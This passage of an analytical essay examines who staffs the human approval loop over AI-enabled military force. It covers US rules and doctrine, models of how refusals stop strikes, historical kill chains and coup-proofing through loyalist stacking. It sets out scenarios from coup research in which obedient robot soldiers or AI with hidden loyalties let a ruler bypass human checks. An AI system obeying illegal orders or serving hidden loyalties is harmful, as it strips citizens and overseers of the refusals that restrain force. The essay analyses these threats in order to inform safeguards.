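# Who staffs the approval loop over automated force

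## What is an approval loop over automated force, and why does it matter who sits in it?

Armed forces use software to find and rank targets and, increasingly, to steer weapons onto them. Many governments that do this promise that a human will stay in control, and officials usually describe that control as a loop. With a *human in the loop*, a person must start or approve each action. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts while a person watches and can interrupt. The approval loop is the group of people whose consent a government requires before an automated or AI-assisted system uses force. An approver is a person in that group whose refusal stops or delays the action.

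The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing, which blocks the strike if they are in the loop but lets it go ahead if they are on the loop. An approver on the loop who is too tired or afraid to object therefore produces the same result as one who agrees.

Public debate about the approval loop has mostly concerned how much time and information the human approver has. In September 2026 witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that AI now shortens targeting decisions so much that the person approving them may have no real chance to judge them. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as Military Times reported. The commission had opened with a story from Kirkuk in 2004, where Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine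 gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

More time and better data would help an approver like Ellison, but they would not change the decisions of someone a ruler had picked because he would always say yes.

### One strike, step by step

Even a small drone strike takes several people today. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, in a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission each drone has a pilot, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. That is three to six people for one drone hitting one target.

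A strike planned by a US headquarters goes through a longer chain. This version is simplified, and the details vary with the theatre and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire).

1. **Nomination.** Targeting software combines sensor feeds and marks a truck as a probable missile launcher. An analyst checks the evidence and decides whether to put the truck forward. An analyst who declines has stopped this nomination, but the next analyst on shift may see the same truck.
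2. **Legal advice.** A military lawyer tells the commander whether the truck is a lawful target, whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the rules of engagement allow the attack. This is advice. The commander can go ahead against it, though that may be awkward to explain to an investigator later.
3. **Authorisation.** A commander who holds delegated authority for the strike says yes or no. A no ends the matter at that level. A more senior commander can still take the decision over.
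4. **Release.** A pilot or drone operator fires. This person can refuse, and must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but risks prosecution for disobeying a lawful one. The commander can also give the mission to another crew.

So the commander and the operator can each stop the strike, the analyst can keep it from starting, and the lawyer only advises. The lawyer would become an approver if a rule required her consent, but she can also be removed from the chain quite easily (Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, removed some of the services' top lawyers in 2025).

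In practice, much of the chain works as *alternative approval*, in which any one of several people can approve a request and a refusal sends it to someone else. It looks like *joint approval*, in which every named approver must agree and any one can block. The rules of engagement name posts, and superiors decide who fills them on a given night.

Automation changes the first and last steps before the ones in between. Software already does much of the work in step 1, and an autonomous weapon does step 4 itself. The commander then approves an area and a period of time instead of one truck, while somebody watches a screen.

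Outsiders seldom learn who approved what. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people by UN and Iranian accounts. US investigators thought US forces had probably fired it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, had picked out the school. The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of the September hearing, according to Military Times.

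### What the rules require, and what they leave open

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never clearly defined "appropriate".

It defines the weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but the operator can step in and end the engagement. The first roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop, and the last to having a human on the loop.

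A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its software finds, identifies and ranks targets and times the shot, as long as the operator decides which target to hit. The operator may choose a particular formation of tanks as the target, but can't choose all tanks of a certain model.

Most autonomous weapons need joint approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need it again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. However, the president nominates all of these officials, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of supervised defensive systems are exempt from the review. The officials also approve types of weapon,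 not individual strikes, so the strike on the truck would not need their approval.

The directive requires training for the operators who approve strikes, and certification of that training, but it doesn't say who chooses the approvers, who vets them or who can dismiss them. The closest it comes to a staffing rule is a requirement that members of an advisory working group, which supports the senior officials, be federal employees or active-duty service members. This rule keeps contractors out of the working group, but it doesn't apply to strike approvers.

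The directive's replacement looks overdue. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the latest update and noted that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In June President Trump gave the department 90 days to revise the text, a period that ended on September 3. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still awaiting the revision in late July, and press coverage of the September hearing still treated the 2023 text as the rule. That text is the latest version known to be in force. CSIS wants the revision to count targeting software as a weapon, which would bring many more machines under review, though the reviewers could be the same people as before.

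In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how the US military decides what to fire at. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and NDTV carried their account. The manual describes current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

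Those lines come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and do not authorize anything yet. Elsewhere, the document warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

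Congress may put some of this into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists its main requirements:

- human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in it and shut it down
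- the military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a repository must collect failures and near misses
- nobody may use AI to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon

The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and writes the existing weapons review into law. The Association mentions no provision on how the military should select or protect the people who make those judgments.

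The bill is not yet law. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed because of the Iran war. The Senate version has been stuck since a procedural vote failed on July 14. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the talks were still going on at the end of the month. If Congress enacts nothing by January 3, 2027, both versions lapse and a new Democratic majority starts again. The autonomy text might well come back, since most of it follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

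On September 30, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon's planned headquarters for these weapons. According to a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the department will send Trump its choice of first permanent commander by January 7, 2027, and the command will reach initial capability by October 1. In early December, the command therefore had a mission and a timetable but no permanent commander.

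Accounts differ on whether Congress must approve the new combatant command. Vincent writes that it requires statutory authorisation. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as with Space Command in 2019, though the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The second account seems better supported because it cites the statute and a precedent. Either way, the four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, which may be the only outside check on the appointment. The memo describes a mission of building and sustaining unmanned forces, but who would approve their strikes is still an open question.

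### The argument that rulers have needed many people

Staffing matters because rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce. All of them can refuse, and a ruler who loses too many of them falls. Power therefore spreads through a society whether or not its constitution provides for that.

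AI that could do these jobs would remove the dependence. A ruler has to earn and keep a soldier's loyalty, whereas the developers of a military robot decide whose orders it follows, and a head of state can pressure the developers. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. Plotters would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out. The paper covers two other dangers, exclusive access to the most capable AI systems and systems with hidden loyalties, but the danger described here bears most directly on the approval loop.

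One proposed remedy is a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could need approval from several officials, and possibly be subject to a judicial veto as well. This approval loop is meant to recreate by regulation a check that human armies provide without anyone planning it, since they can act only if many people consent. It works only if the officials can disagree with the ruler. If the ruler chose all of them and can dismiss all of them, their approvals reflect only the ruler's will. The authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards while seizing power.

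The main reason for doubt is that such forces do not exist. Forethought acknowledges that all three dangers depend on AI much more advanced than today's. CSIS finds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that most unmanned systems become useless when they lose the link to their operator. The same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Its more careful passage describes Russia as coming closest, with a drone called the V2U. Anthropic, an AI company that fell out with the Pentagon over this issue, says its technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

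This doubt is serious, but it is mostly about timing, and it applies more to the case in which no people remain than to the one in which a few do. At three to six people per drone, a hundred simultaneous strikes take 300 to 600 people. If software flies the drones and one commander supervises a hundred of them, the number who can refuse drops to a handful, few enough for a ruler to hand-pick. Drones already carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS figures, and the paper describes software as the only way to cut the crews.

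### Four variables, and what counts as packing

Four properties of an approval loop decide how much a veto inside it is worth.

- **Number:** how many approvers there are, and whether all must agree or any one will do.
- **Selection:** who the appointer is, meaning the person or body that chooses an approver, and from what pool.
- **Vetting:** what checks a candidate must pass, and who runs them.
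- **Independence:** what can happen to an approver who refuses, above all whether the ruler can dismiss, transfer or prosecute that person.

A loop can do well on one criterion and badly on the rest. For example, twenty approvers whom a ruler can fire at will do well only on number.

*Packing* means filling approver posts with people chosen because they will approve what the ruler wants. A *loyalist* is an approver who gives or withholds consent as the ruler wishes, regardless of the law or the facts of the case. Neither word implies that anyone broke a rule. An elected president may lawfully replace under secretaries and generals, and has good reason to, because voters cannot steer a government whose officials ignore the election's winner. An official can also share the president's politics without being a loyalist.

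A president who appoints an under secretary because she wants to buy drones faster is carrying out a policy, but he is packing the post if he appoints her because she will sign whatever he sends. The two appointments look the same from outside, and may for years, until she receives an order she ought to refuse.

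## How do the number and arrangement of approvers change the chance of a refusal?

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which approvers will turn out to be loyalists, so an approval loop has to work even if some of them are. Adding approvers is the obvious precaution, but how much it helps depends on whether all of them must agree, how alike they are and how many strikes each approval covers. A simple probability model with made-up refusal rates shows roughly how large these effects could be.

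### When everyone must agree

Suppose a ruler orders an unlawful strike that needs the consent of seven people. Each has a probability p = 0.2 of refusing, whatever the others do, and so a probability of 0.8 of consenting. Under joint approval the strike goes ahead only if all seven consent. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so this happens with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The other 79% of the time, at least one person refuses and the strike stops. For n approvers:

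chance of a block = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single approver would have stopped the strike 20% of the time. Adding the other six raises that to 79%, even though each approver is no more likely to refuse than before. But adding approvers can't make up for very timid ones. If each has a 1% chance of refusing, seven of them block only 7% of the time.

A loyalist never refuses what the ruler wants, so only the other approvers might block him. If the ruler fills four of the seven posts with loyalists, the chance of a block is 49%. If he fills six, it is still 20%. He has to fill all seven to be certain of approval, and a ruler with a small loyal following may run short of candidates.

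### When any one will do

Under alternative approval, a ruler who may ask all seven approvers fails only if all seven refuse, which has probability 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Extra approvers weaken the loop here because each one gives the ruler another chance of a yes. He fails 20% of the time with one approver and 4% with two. If any approver on the list is a loyalist who always says yes, the ruler never fails.

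Real loops often mix the two arrangements, because someone has to stand in for officers who are asleep, travelling or out of radio contact. Suppose seven posts must all agree, but each has a deputy who can also consent on its behalf. A post now refuses only if both people refuse, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance of a block drops from 79% to 25%, even though the loop has twice as many people in it. Deputies who can step in only when the approver is unreachable lower that chance far less than deputies who can step in after a refusal.

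### When approvers think alike

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption in the model. Approvers may owe their jobs to the same person, rely on the same legal memo or look at the same software's ranking of targets. A crude way to include this is to say that with probability c all the approvers act as one person, who refuses with probability p, and that otherwise they decide independently. Under joint approval:

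chance of a block = cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose any one approver can block an action, each refuses with probability p = 0.2, and all of them make the same decision with probability c = 0.5, but otherwise decide independently. The chance that seven approvers block the action is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.79, or about 50%. Each additional approver raises this chance by less, and even an unlimited number would block only 60% of the time, because half the time they all make the same decision.

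Under alternative approval, dependence has the opposite effect. The last term becomes (1 − c)pⁿ, and the chance of a block rises from almost nothing to about 10%. If every officer on the list learned the same law of war and takes it seriously, a ruler who asks them one after another may be refused by all seven. The table gives the chance of a block when p = 0.2.

| Approvers | Joint, independent | Joint, c = 0.5 | Alternative, independent | Alternative, c = 0.5 |
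|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 7 | 79% | 50% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% | almost 0 | 10% |

### Drawing a panel by lot

A lottery can keep a ruler from choosing the approvers for a particular strike. Suppose a strike needs the consent of three people drawn at random from a pool of 30, of whom 10 are loyalists. The chance that all three are loyalists is 10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28, or about 3%. If 20 of the 30 are loyalists, the chance is about 28%.

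A mixed panel may still approve the strike. If each non-loyalist refuses with probability 0.2, as before, a random panel blocks the strike 35% of the time with 10 loyalists in the pool and 19% with 20. A panel with no loyalists would block it 49% of the time.

The lottery also loses much of its value if the ruler can repeat it. If he can draw up to ten panels and stop when he gets three loyalists, his chance of an all-loyal panel rises from 3% to 26%. With 20 loyalists in the pool, it rises from 28% to 96%. Even without an open power to redraw, he may be able to do this if his staff can declare a panel member sick or find a problem with her security clearance.

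### One approval for a thousand strikes

Suppose a ruler wants a thousand strikes and a single approver refuses any given request with probability 0.2. If she decides on the campaign as a whole, he gets all thousand strikes 80% of the time and none otherwise. If she decides on each strike separately, he gets about 800 and almost never the full thousand. Both arrangements block the same number of strikes on average, but a single decision makes the result all or nothing.

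A single approval for a whole campaign is weaker in other ways. An approver who looks at each strike can refuse the worst ones and learn as she goes. If the fortieth of 1,000 strikes hits a school, she can refuse the remaining 960, whereas someone who approved the whole campaign needs a separate power to withdraw consent. The ruler also needs the campaign approver's cooperation only once, at a time that suits him.

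The gap between blanket and separate approval is widest for plans that fail if any part fails. Suppose the approver refuses one request in a thousand. A plan with a thousand parts would then be approved in full 99.9% of the time if it needed one blanket approval, but only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if each part needed its own.

The drawback is time, since a thousand approvals at 30 seconds each take one person more than eight hours. This makes a blanket approval tempting even for an honest commander.

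### The seven sign-offs for Yemen and Somalia

The US campaign against suspected terrorists in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 is a useful test of the model because its approval process leaked. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that there were seven decision makers, including the president, and that one dissent halted an operation. It named five of the seven. The leaked Pentagon slides, in The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015), describe the steps but don't give the number of decision makers.

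The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes the two stages of approval. First, a task force of the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secret raids, built a case against a person and condensed it into a profile called a "baseball card". The file went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary and the top committees of the National Security Council to President Obama. If he approved the target, the task force had 60 days to strike. The strike itself then required agreement from the regional command, the US ambassador, the CIA station chief and the host government, and a refusal by any one of them stopped it ("One Disagrees = STOP" on the slide).

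If all seven had been independent, with p = 0.2, they would have blocked 79% of bad strikes. The real figure was probably much lower, partly because objections in Washington didn't necessarily block a strike. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which Obama issued just after the period in the slides, the head of the agency proposing a target could approve it if the other agency heads were unanimous and the president knew. If they disagreed and the agency still wanted to go ahead, the president decided. An objection therefore sent the case to the president and made him answer for it, which has some value. But if the loop is meant to restrain the president, the agency heads had no veto.

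The host government was the only approver that didn't work for the president, and its consent was often nominal. Somalia's security minister told The Intercept that his government sometimes heard of a strike in advance and sometimes while it was under way. A former Yemeni official said that the Americans "almost never" coordinated strikes with President Saleh but were more likely to do so with his successor. He thought that by 2015 they no longer bothered to tell anyone.

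The approvers also depended on the same intelligence. Much of it came from intercepted communications, often supplied by foreign governments with their own agendas. If the profile named the wrong man, everyone who relied on it could make the same mistake. This is the c in the model, and adding approvers does little to reduce it.

There is little evidence that anyone used the veto. The slides record a failed strike on June 23, 2011, against a man in Somalia codenamed Peckham, and list "Problems with Approval Authorities" among the causes, along with command-and-control trouble and an aircraft malfunction. The approval problems could have been a refusal or a late answer. US forces killed him the following January. The study attributes delays mainly to missing intelligence. Still, a veto can work without showing up in the record if the task force doesn't propose strikes it expects someone to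 refuse.

The CIA flew its own drones over Yemen and reportedly had its own target list and rules, so a request that failed in one chain could in principle have gone through the other. There is no evidence that this happened. PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List* describes a looser process in roughly the same years, with regional commanders holding delegated authority for Yemen. The seven sign-offs may therefore describe how the process worked on paper better than how it worked in practice.

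### What changed in 2025

President Biden's 2022 rules required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones (Kokotakis, 2023). Trump rescinded them on January 30, 2025, and brought back the rules from his first term. Those were still in force according to the White House's latest annual *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, published in February 2026.

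The reinstated text, the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), is public in redacted form. Under it, an agency seeks approval for a set of "operating principles", which can cover "a persistent campaign of direct action" and set the level at which officers approve individual operations. The president must approve any campaign against a group that no earlier proposal covers, and the redactions hide some of the other cases that need his approval. One approval can therefore cover many strikes, and the public text gives no fixed number.

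Hegseth then signed a directive giving commanders more freedom. CBS News dates it to his February 2025 meeting with leaders of US Africa Command (AFRICOM) in Germany, while IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) puts it in January. The CBS date looks more reliable because CBS names the place and Hegseth confirmed the story. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*, commanders no longer need case-by-case approval from Washington. It is unclear whether the ambassador, the station chief and the host government still have to agree. CBS News reported that all three had to in Trump's first term, with some exceptions for host governments.

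Strikes in Somalia rose to 124 in 2025, nearly double the previous record of 63 in 2019. An AFRICOM spokeswoman linked the increase to the directive. David Sterman of New America, a think tank that tracks the strikes, also saw "a demand signal from the White House for escalation", and it isn't possible to separate the two causes from strike counts alone. AFRICOM had counted at least 68 strikes by June 23, 2026 (DeCamp 2026, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, Antiwar.com), but had announced only 91 by early November (DeCamp 2026, *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*). At that pace, 2026 will end with fewer strikes than 2025, though the White House has announced no tighter rules. This suggests that demand for strikes matters a good deal.

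It is also hard to tell whether the extra strikes were worse ones. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates in the spring of 2025.

The directive weakened the check on a reckless commander, who no longer needs Washington's approval for each strike. It weakened the check on a reckless president less, mainly by giving officials in Washington fewer chances to object to a particular target, because the president already had final authority.

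### Submarine B-59

The best-known story of a single veto comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, US ships and aircraft were harassing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it but needed two other officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, treats the two-officer rule as established. If it is right, Arkhipov was there partly by luck, because he was chief of staff of a brigade of four submarines and could sail on only one. If each approver independently refuses with probability p = 0.2, two approvers block a launch 36% of the time and one blocks it 20% of the time.

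The evidence that Arkhipov formally blocked a launch is weak. The story comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept unit on B-59. In Orlov's account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the captain, Savitsky, raged that he would sink the Americans but then calmed down. He decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Nobody overrules the captain in this account.

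Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told a different story in 2012 (National Security Archive, 2022). In his version, B-59 had already surfaced when Savitsky mistook searchlights and gunfire for an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

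Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, a talk in Moscow in 1997, he mentioned neither a veto nor his own part. He said that within a couple of minutes it "became clear" that the plane was firing past the boat. He resented the publicity and had reason to play the incident down, so his silence is not conclusive. The Archive's summary of the talk adds that in war the captain "certainly was authorized to use his weapons", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that two others had to consent.

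Even so, Arkhipov may well have prevented a launch. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov did it because he had the standing to call the captain back and a better view of the Americans. The model leaves out both, because its approvers only vote. Real approvers talk to each other, and one person's doubt can spread to the others or be dropped.

### What extra vetoes cost

Requiring all seven approvers to agree makes them more likely to stop a crime, but also more likely to stop a legitimate strike. If each approver independently and wrongly refuses a lawful and necessary strike 5% of the time, a single approver blocks 5% of such strikes and seven block about 30%.

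Approval takes time even when every approver says yes. The longer version of the leaked study, The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015), notes that approval usually required several months of intelligence work. Much of that work went into identifying the target, so the number of approvers doesn't explain all of the delay. The 60-day limit was supposed to keep approvals current, but if it ran out, analysts had to start the case again, according to a former senior special operations officer. This could create pressure to shoot while the approval lasted.

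Joint approval can also end in deadlock, and rule-makers usually provide a way to resolve it. Obama's 2013 rules sent disagreements to the president. They also let an agency bring him a plan outside the normal conditions when a "fleeting opportunity" arose, after as much consultation as time allowed. Defensive strikes can avoid deadlock too, because the regional command can typically authorise them without the White House. It therefore matters who decides that a strike is defensive. Without some way around a deadlock, approval could stall during a real attack. But if disagreements go to the ruler, he can get past any approver by waiting for a deadlock.

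Finally, people may refuse less often when they know that others are checking too. An analyst may assume that the lawyer will catch a mistake, and the lawyer may assume that the commander will. In the model, p then falls as n rises, but it would have to fall a long way before extra approvers made a refusal less likely. Seven independent approvers under joint approval are more likely to produce a refusal than one approver with p = 0.2, as long as each refuses more than about 3% of the time. If the seven act as one person half the time, that threshold rises to about 6%.

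## How have rulers filled armed forces with loyalists, and does automation make it easier?

Under joint approval, a ruler can be certain of a yes only if every approver is a loyalist. Rulers who feared their own armies have long worked on a larger version of this problem. Political scientists call their measures to prevent a military coup *coup-proofing*, and some of the best-studied examples come from Arab states. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts 55 attempted coups in those states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Assad took power and kept it until he died in 2000. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979, survived a long war with Iran and a defeat in Kuwait, and fell only when a US-led army invaded in 2003.

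### Five measures in three countries

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, traced the survival of these two rulers and of the Saudi monarchy to five measures:

- The ruler gives the posts that a coup would need to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of his sect, and lets other groups fill the less sensitive ones.
- He builds a *parallel force*, an armed body outside the regular army's command, and keeps it near the capital, partly to deter the army.
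- Several security agencies watch the army and one another, and each has its own line to the leadership.
- The regular army gets good technical training.
- The state finds the money for all of this, mostly from oil in Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

Training the army well can help protect a ruler who fears it. Skilled officers can estimate how much force a coup would take against a well-armed guard. They conclude that they need more units, so they have to let more people in on the plot, and every extra message gives informers another chance to hear of it.

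Rulers have often filled armed forces with loyalists through *ethnic stacking*, which means recruiting or promoting soldiers by their ethnic, regional or family ties to the ruler. A shared tribe or sect is a sign of loyalty that is easy to check and hard to fake. Some regimes also place party officers beside commanders to supervise them.

Complicity in abuses can also keep people from defecting. Quinlivan writes that Iraqi security agents had taken part in so many abuses that they could not simply change sides after a coup. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison from 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. An approver who has consented to one unlawful strike might feel similarly trapped and find the next one harder to refuse.

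### How the guards recruited, and who commanded them

The Saudi National Guard grew out of the tribal army of Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder. It drew its men from the tribes that had stood by him in 1929, when some of his own fighters revolted. The regular army recruited heavily from the Hejaz, a region he had conquered. In the 1970s the government decided to station the army in expensive new bases near the frontiers and to put the guard's main garrisons between the army and the capital.

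Iraq's Republican Guard was a small unit in Baghdad when the Baath Party took power in 1968. Saddam, then a party organiser, restaffed it with party members from the army and increasingly with men from Tikrit, his home town. In 1976 the government banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or birthplace, because the dominance of Tikritis had become embarrassing. The party's files still recorded every member's tribe, and Saddam used them to put people he trusted in key posts and move those he distrusted away from power.

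In Syria, Assad belonged to the Alawites, a religious minority that French colonial officials had recruited into the army along with other minorities. He gave his brother Rifaat command of the Defense Companies, which guarded airfields and government buildings around Damascus and got the newest tanks first. Other commanders with personal ties to Assad led the special forces and an armoured division near the capital.

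Quinlivan argues that a guard like this needs only enough loyal troops and heavy weapons to fight the rebel units that could reach the capital quickly, and that it should report directly to the ruler, not through the defence ministry. The regular army can then be large and include many soldiers who dislike the ruler.

### The arithmetic of a loyal army

The weakness of recruiting from one's own people is that there may not be enough of them. Quinlivan worked this out for Syria, where Alawites made up about 12% of the population, or 120 people in every 1,000. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of Syrians. If the same was true of Alawites, and every one of those men served:

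120 × 0.114 ≈ 13.7 men per 1,000 Syrians

For comparison, the United States has slightly more than two uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, and security forces in Northern Ireland during the Troubles needed as many as 20. Putting every Alawite man of that age in uniform would therefore provide several times the number needed to police a calm country, but fewer than Northern Ireland required. Including men in their forties would still raise the ratio to only 18.4.

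Field armies need far more people. In Iraq, men aged 20 to 39 were 13.9% of the population, so even if all of them served, a division with 10,000 lower-ranking troops would require a community of more than 70,000 people. Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, was only about 0.1% of Iraqis. Iraq had roughly 20 million people in the mid-1990s, so the tribe would have had about 20,000 members, including some 2,780 men of that age, fewer than a third of the lower-ranking troops needed for one division.

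The war with Iran exposed this limit. The Republican Guard had one brigade when the war began in 1980 and seven by 1986. In March 1987 Saddam and his commanders met to discuss whether their defensive strategy might lose the war, and they decided to expand the guard so that it could attack. It grew to 28 brigades in six commands, each about the size of a division. The Tikritis could not fill a force of that size, so the guard took competent soldiers from the regular army, drafted college students and recruited from many communities. This made it better at fighting but less reliable for protecting the regime. After the Gulf War the regime formed a new Special Republican Guard inside the old one, partly to protect itself from the ordinary guard.

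### How many approvers could one tribe supply?

Quinlivan wrote about soldiers, so applying his method to approvers is an inference. Suppose an automated force needs the joint approval of seven people, day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each post needs about five people to cover shifts and leave, and the whole loop needs 35. The table shows how large a community could supply the people needed if every man aged 20 to 39 served. This is the number of people needed divided by 0.139. The third row is based on an estimate of three to six people per drone in today's missions in Ukraine, again with five people for each post.

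| Task | People needed | Community needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ranks of one division | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| Lower ranks of six divisions | 60,000 | 432,000 |
| Crews for 100 drone strikes at a time, day and night | 1,500–3,000 | 11,000–22,000 |
| Seven approvers, day and night | 35 | 250 |

A tribe of 20,000 could barely crew the drones, with nobody left for anything else. But it could fill the 35 places in the approval loop with 1.3% of its young men. Even if only one in twenty of them were both competent and trustworthy, it would have 139 candidates. The true pool is larger, since women and men of 60 can also be approvers.

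A ruler who needs only 35 people can also be much choosier than one who needs 60,000 guards. He can fill every post with people he has known for decades. A force of 60,000 has to include people the ruler knows little about, and some of them will refuse an order to shoot at a crowd.

The calculation leaves out the mechanics, programmers, signallers and ammunition handlers who keep an automated force running. They would far outnumber the approvers, and they could stop work. But they would often not know what an aircraft was about to attack, so they would have less chance than a pilot or gunner to object to a particular strike. The calculation also assumes that machines can do what the guards did, including holding streets and buildings, which no existing force can do without large numbers of people.

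### Stacking can provoke the coup it should prevent

Filling an army with loyalists takes jobs from people who already have weapons. Kristen Harkness, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, studied the consequences using archival data she compiled on African militaries. Countries that built ethnic armies after independence, when their officer corps was already diverse, had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others. This is probably because officers from other groups could see that their careers were ending while they still commanded troops.

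Undoing the arrangement was dangerous too. When elections brought in leaders who did not share the ethnic identity of the army they inherited, the propensity for coups rose from under 25% to 66%. These are patterns in historical data, and governments that chose to build ethnic armies may have had more enemies to begin with. Still, a fourfold difference is large, and the rise after elections supports the same conclusion, because in both situations soldiers stood to lose their position.

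Harkness later led work on the Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset, which covers the whole continent from decolonisation to 2018. According to the University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power* (2021), 32.1% of leaders stacked their security institutions. Leaders who created a paramilitary unit from their own ethnic group and controlled it personally ruled for an average of 147.7 months. Those who stacked only the regular military lasted 111.2 months, and those who did not stack at all lasted 71.5.

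The gap between 147.7 and 71.5 months can't be taken as the effect of stacking. Leaders of consolidated democracies almost never stacked, so the leaders who didn't stack include many who left office because they lost an election or reached a term limit. Stacking also takes time, and a leader overthrown in his first year may not have had enough of it.

Comparing only leaders who stacked avoids some of these problems. Those who manipulated only the highest ranks ruled for 132.1 months on average, against 111.1 for those who stacked the whole officer corps and 97.0 for those who went down to the rank and file. Rulers already in trouble may stack more deeply, which would produce the same pattern. But stacking only the top ranks may also help a ruler last, since it excludes fewer people. In ADF Magazine's *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020), Harkness describes countries where ethnic loyalty controls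 only "the very top of the command hierarchy" and rulers take care to include other groups below.

An automated force with a small approval loop would have almost no one below its top layer. A ruler could fill only a few dozen posts with loyalists and have as much control as he would over an army filled with loyalists at many levels. But he would lose the goodwill that comes from employing everyone else, and the existing army might notice that he planned to replace it.

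### Parallel forces make coups fail more than they deter them

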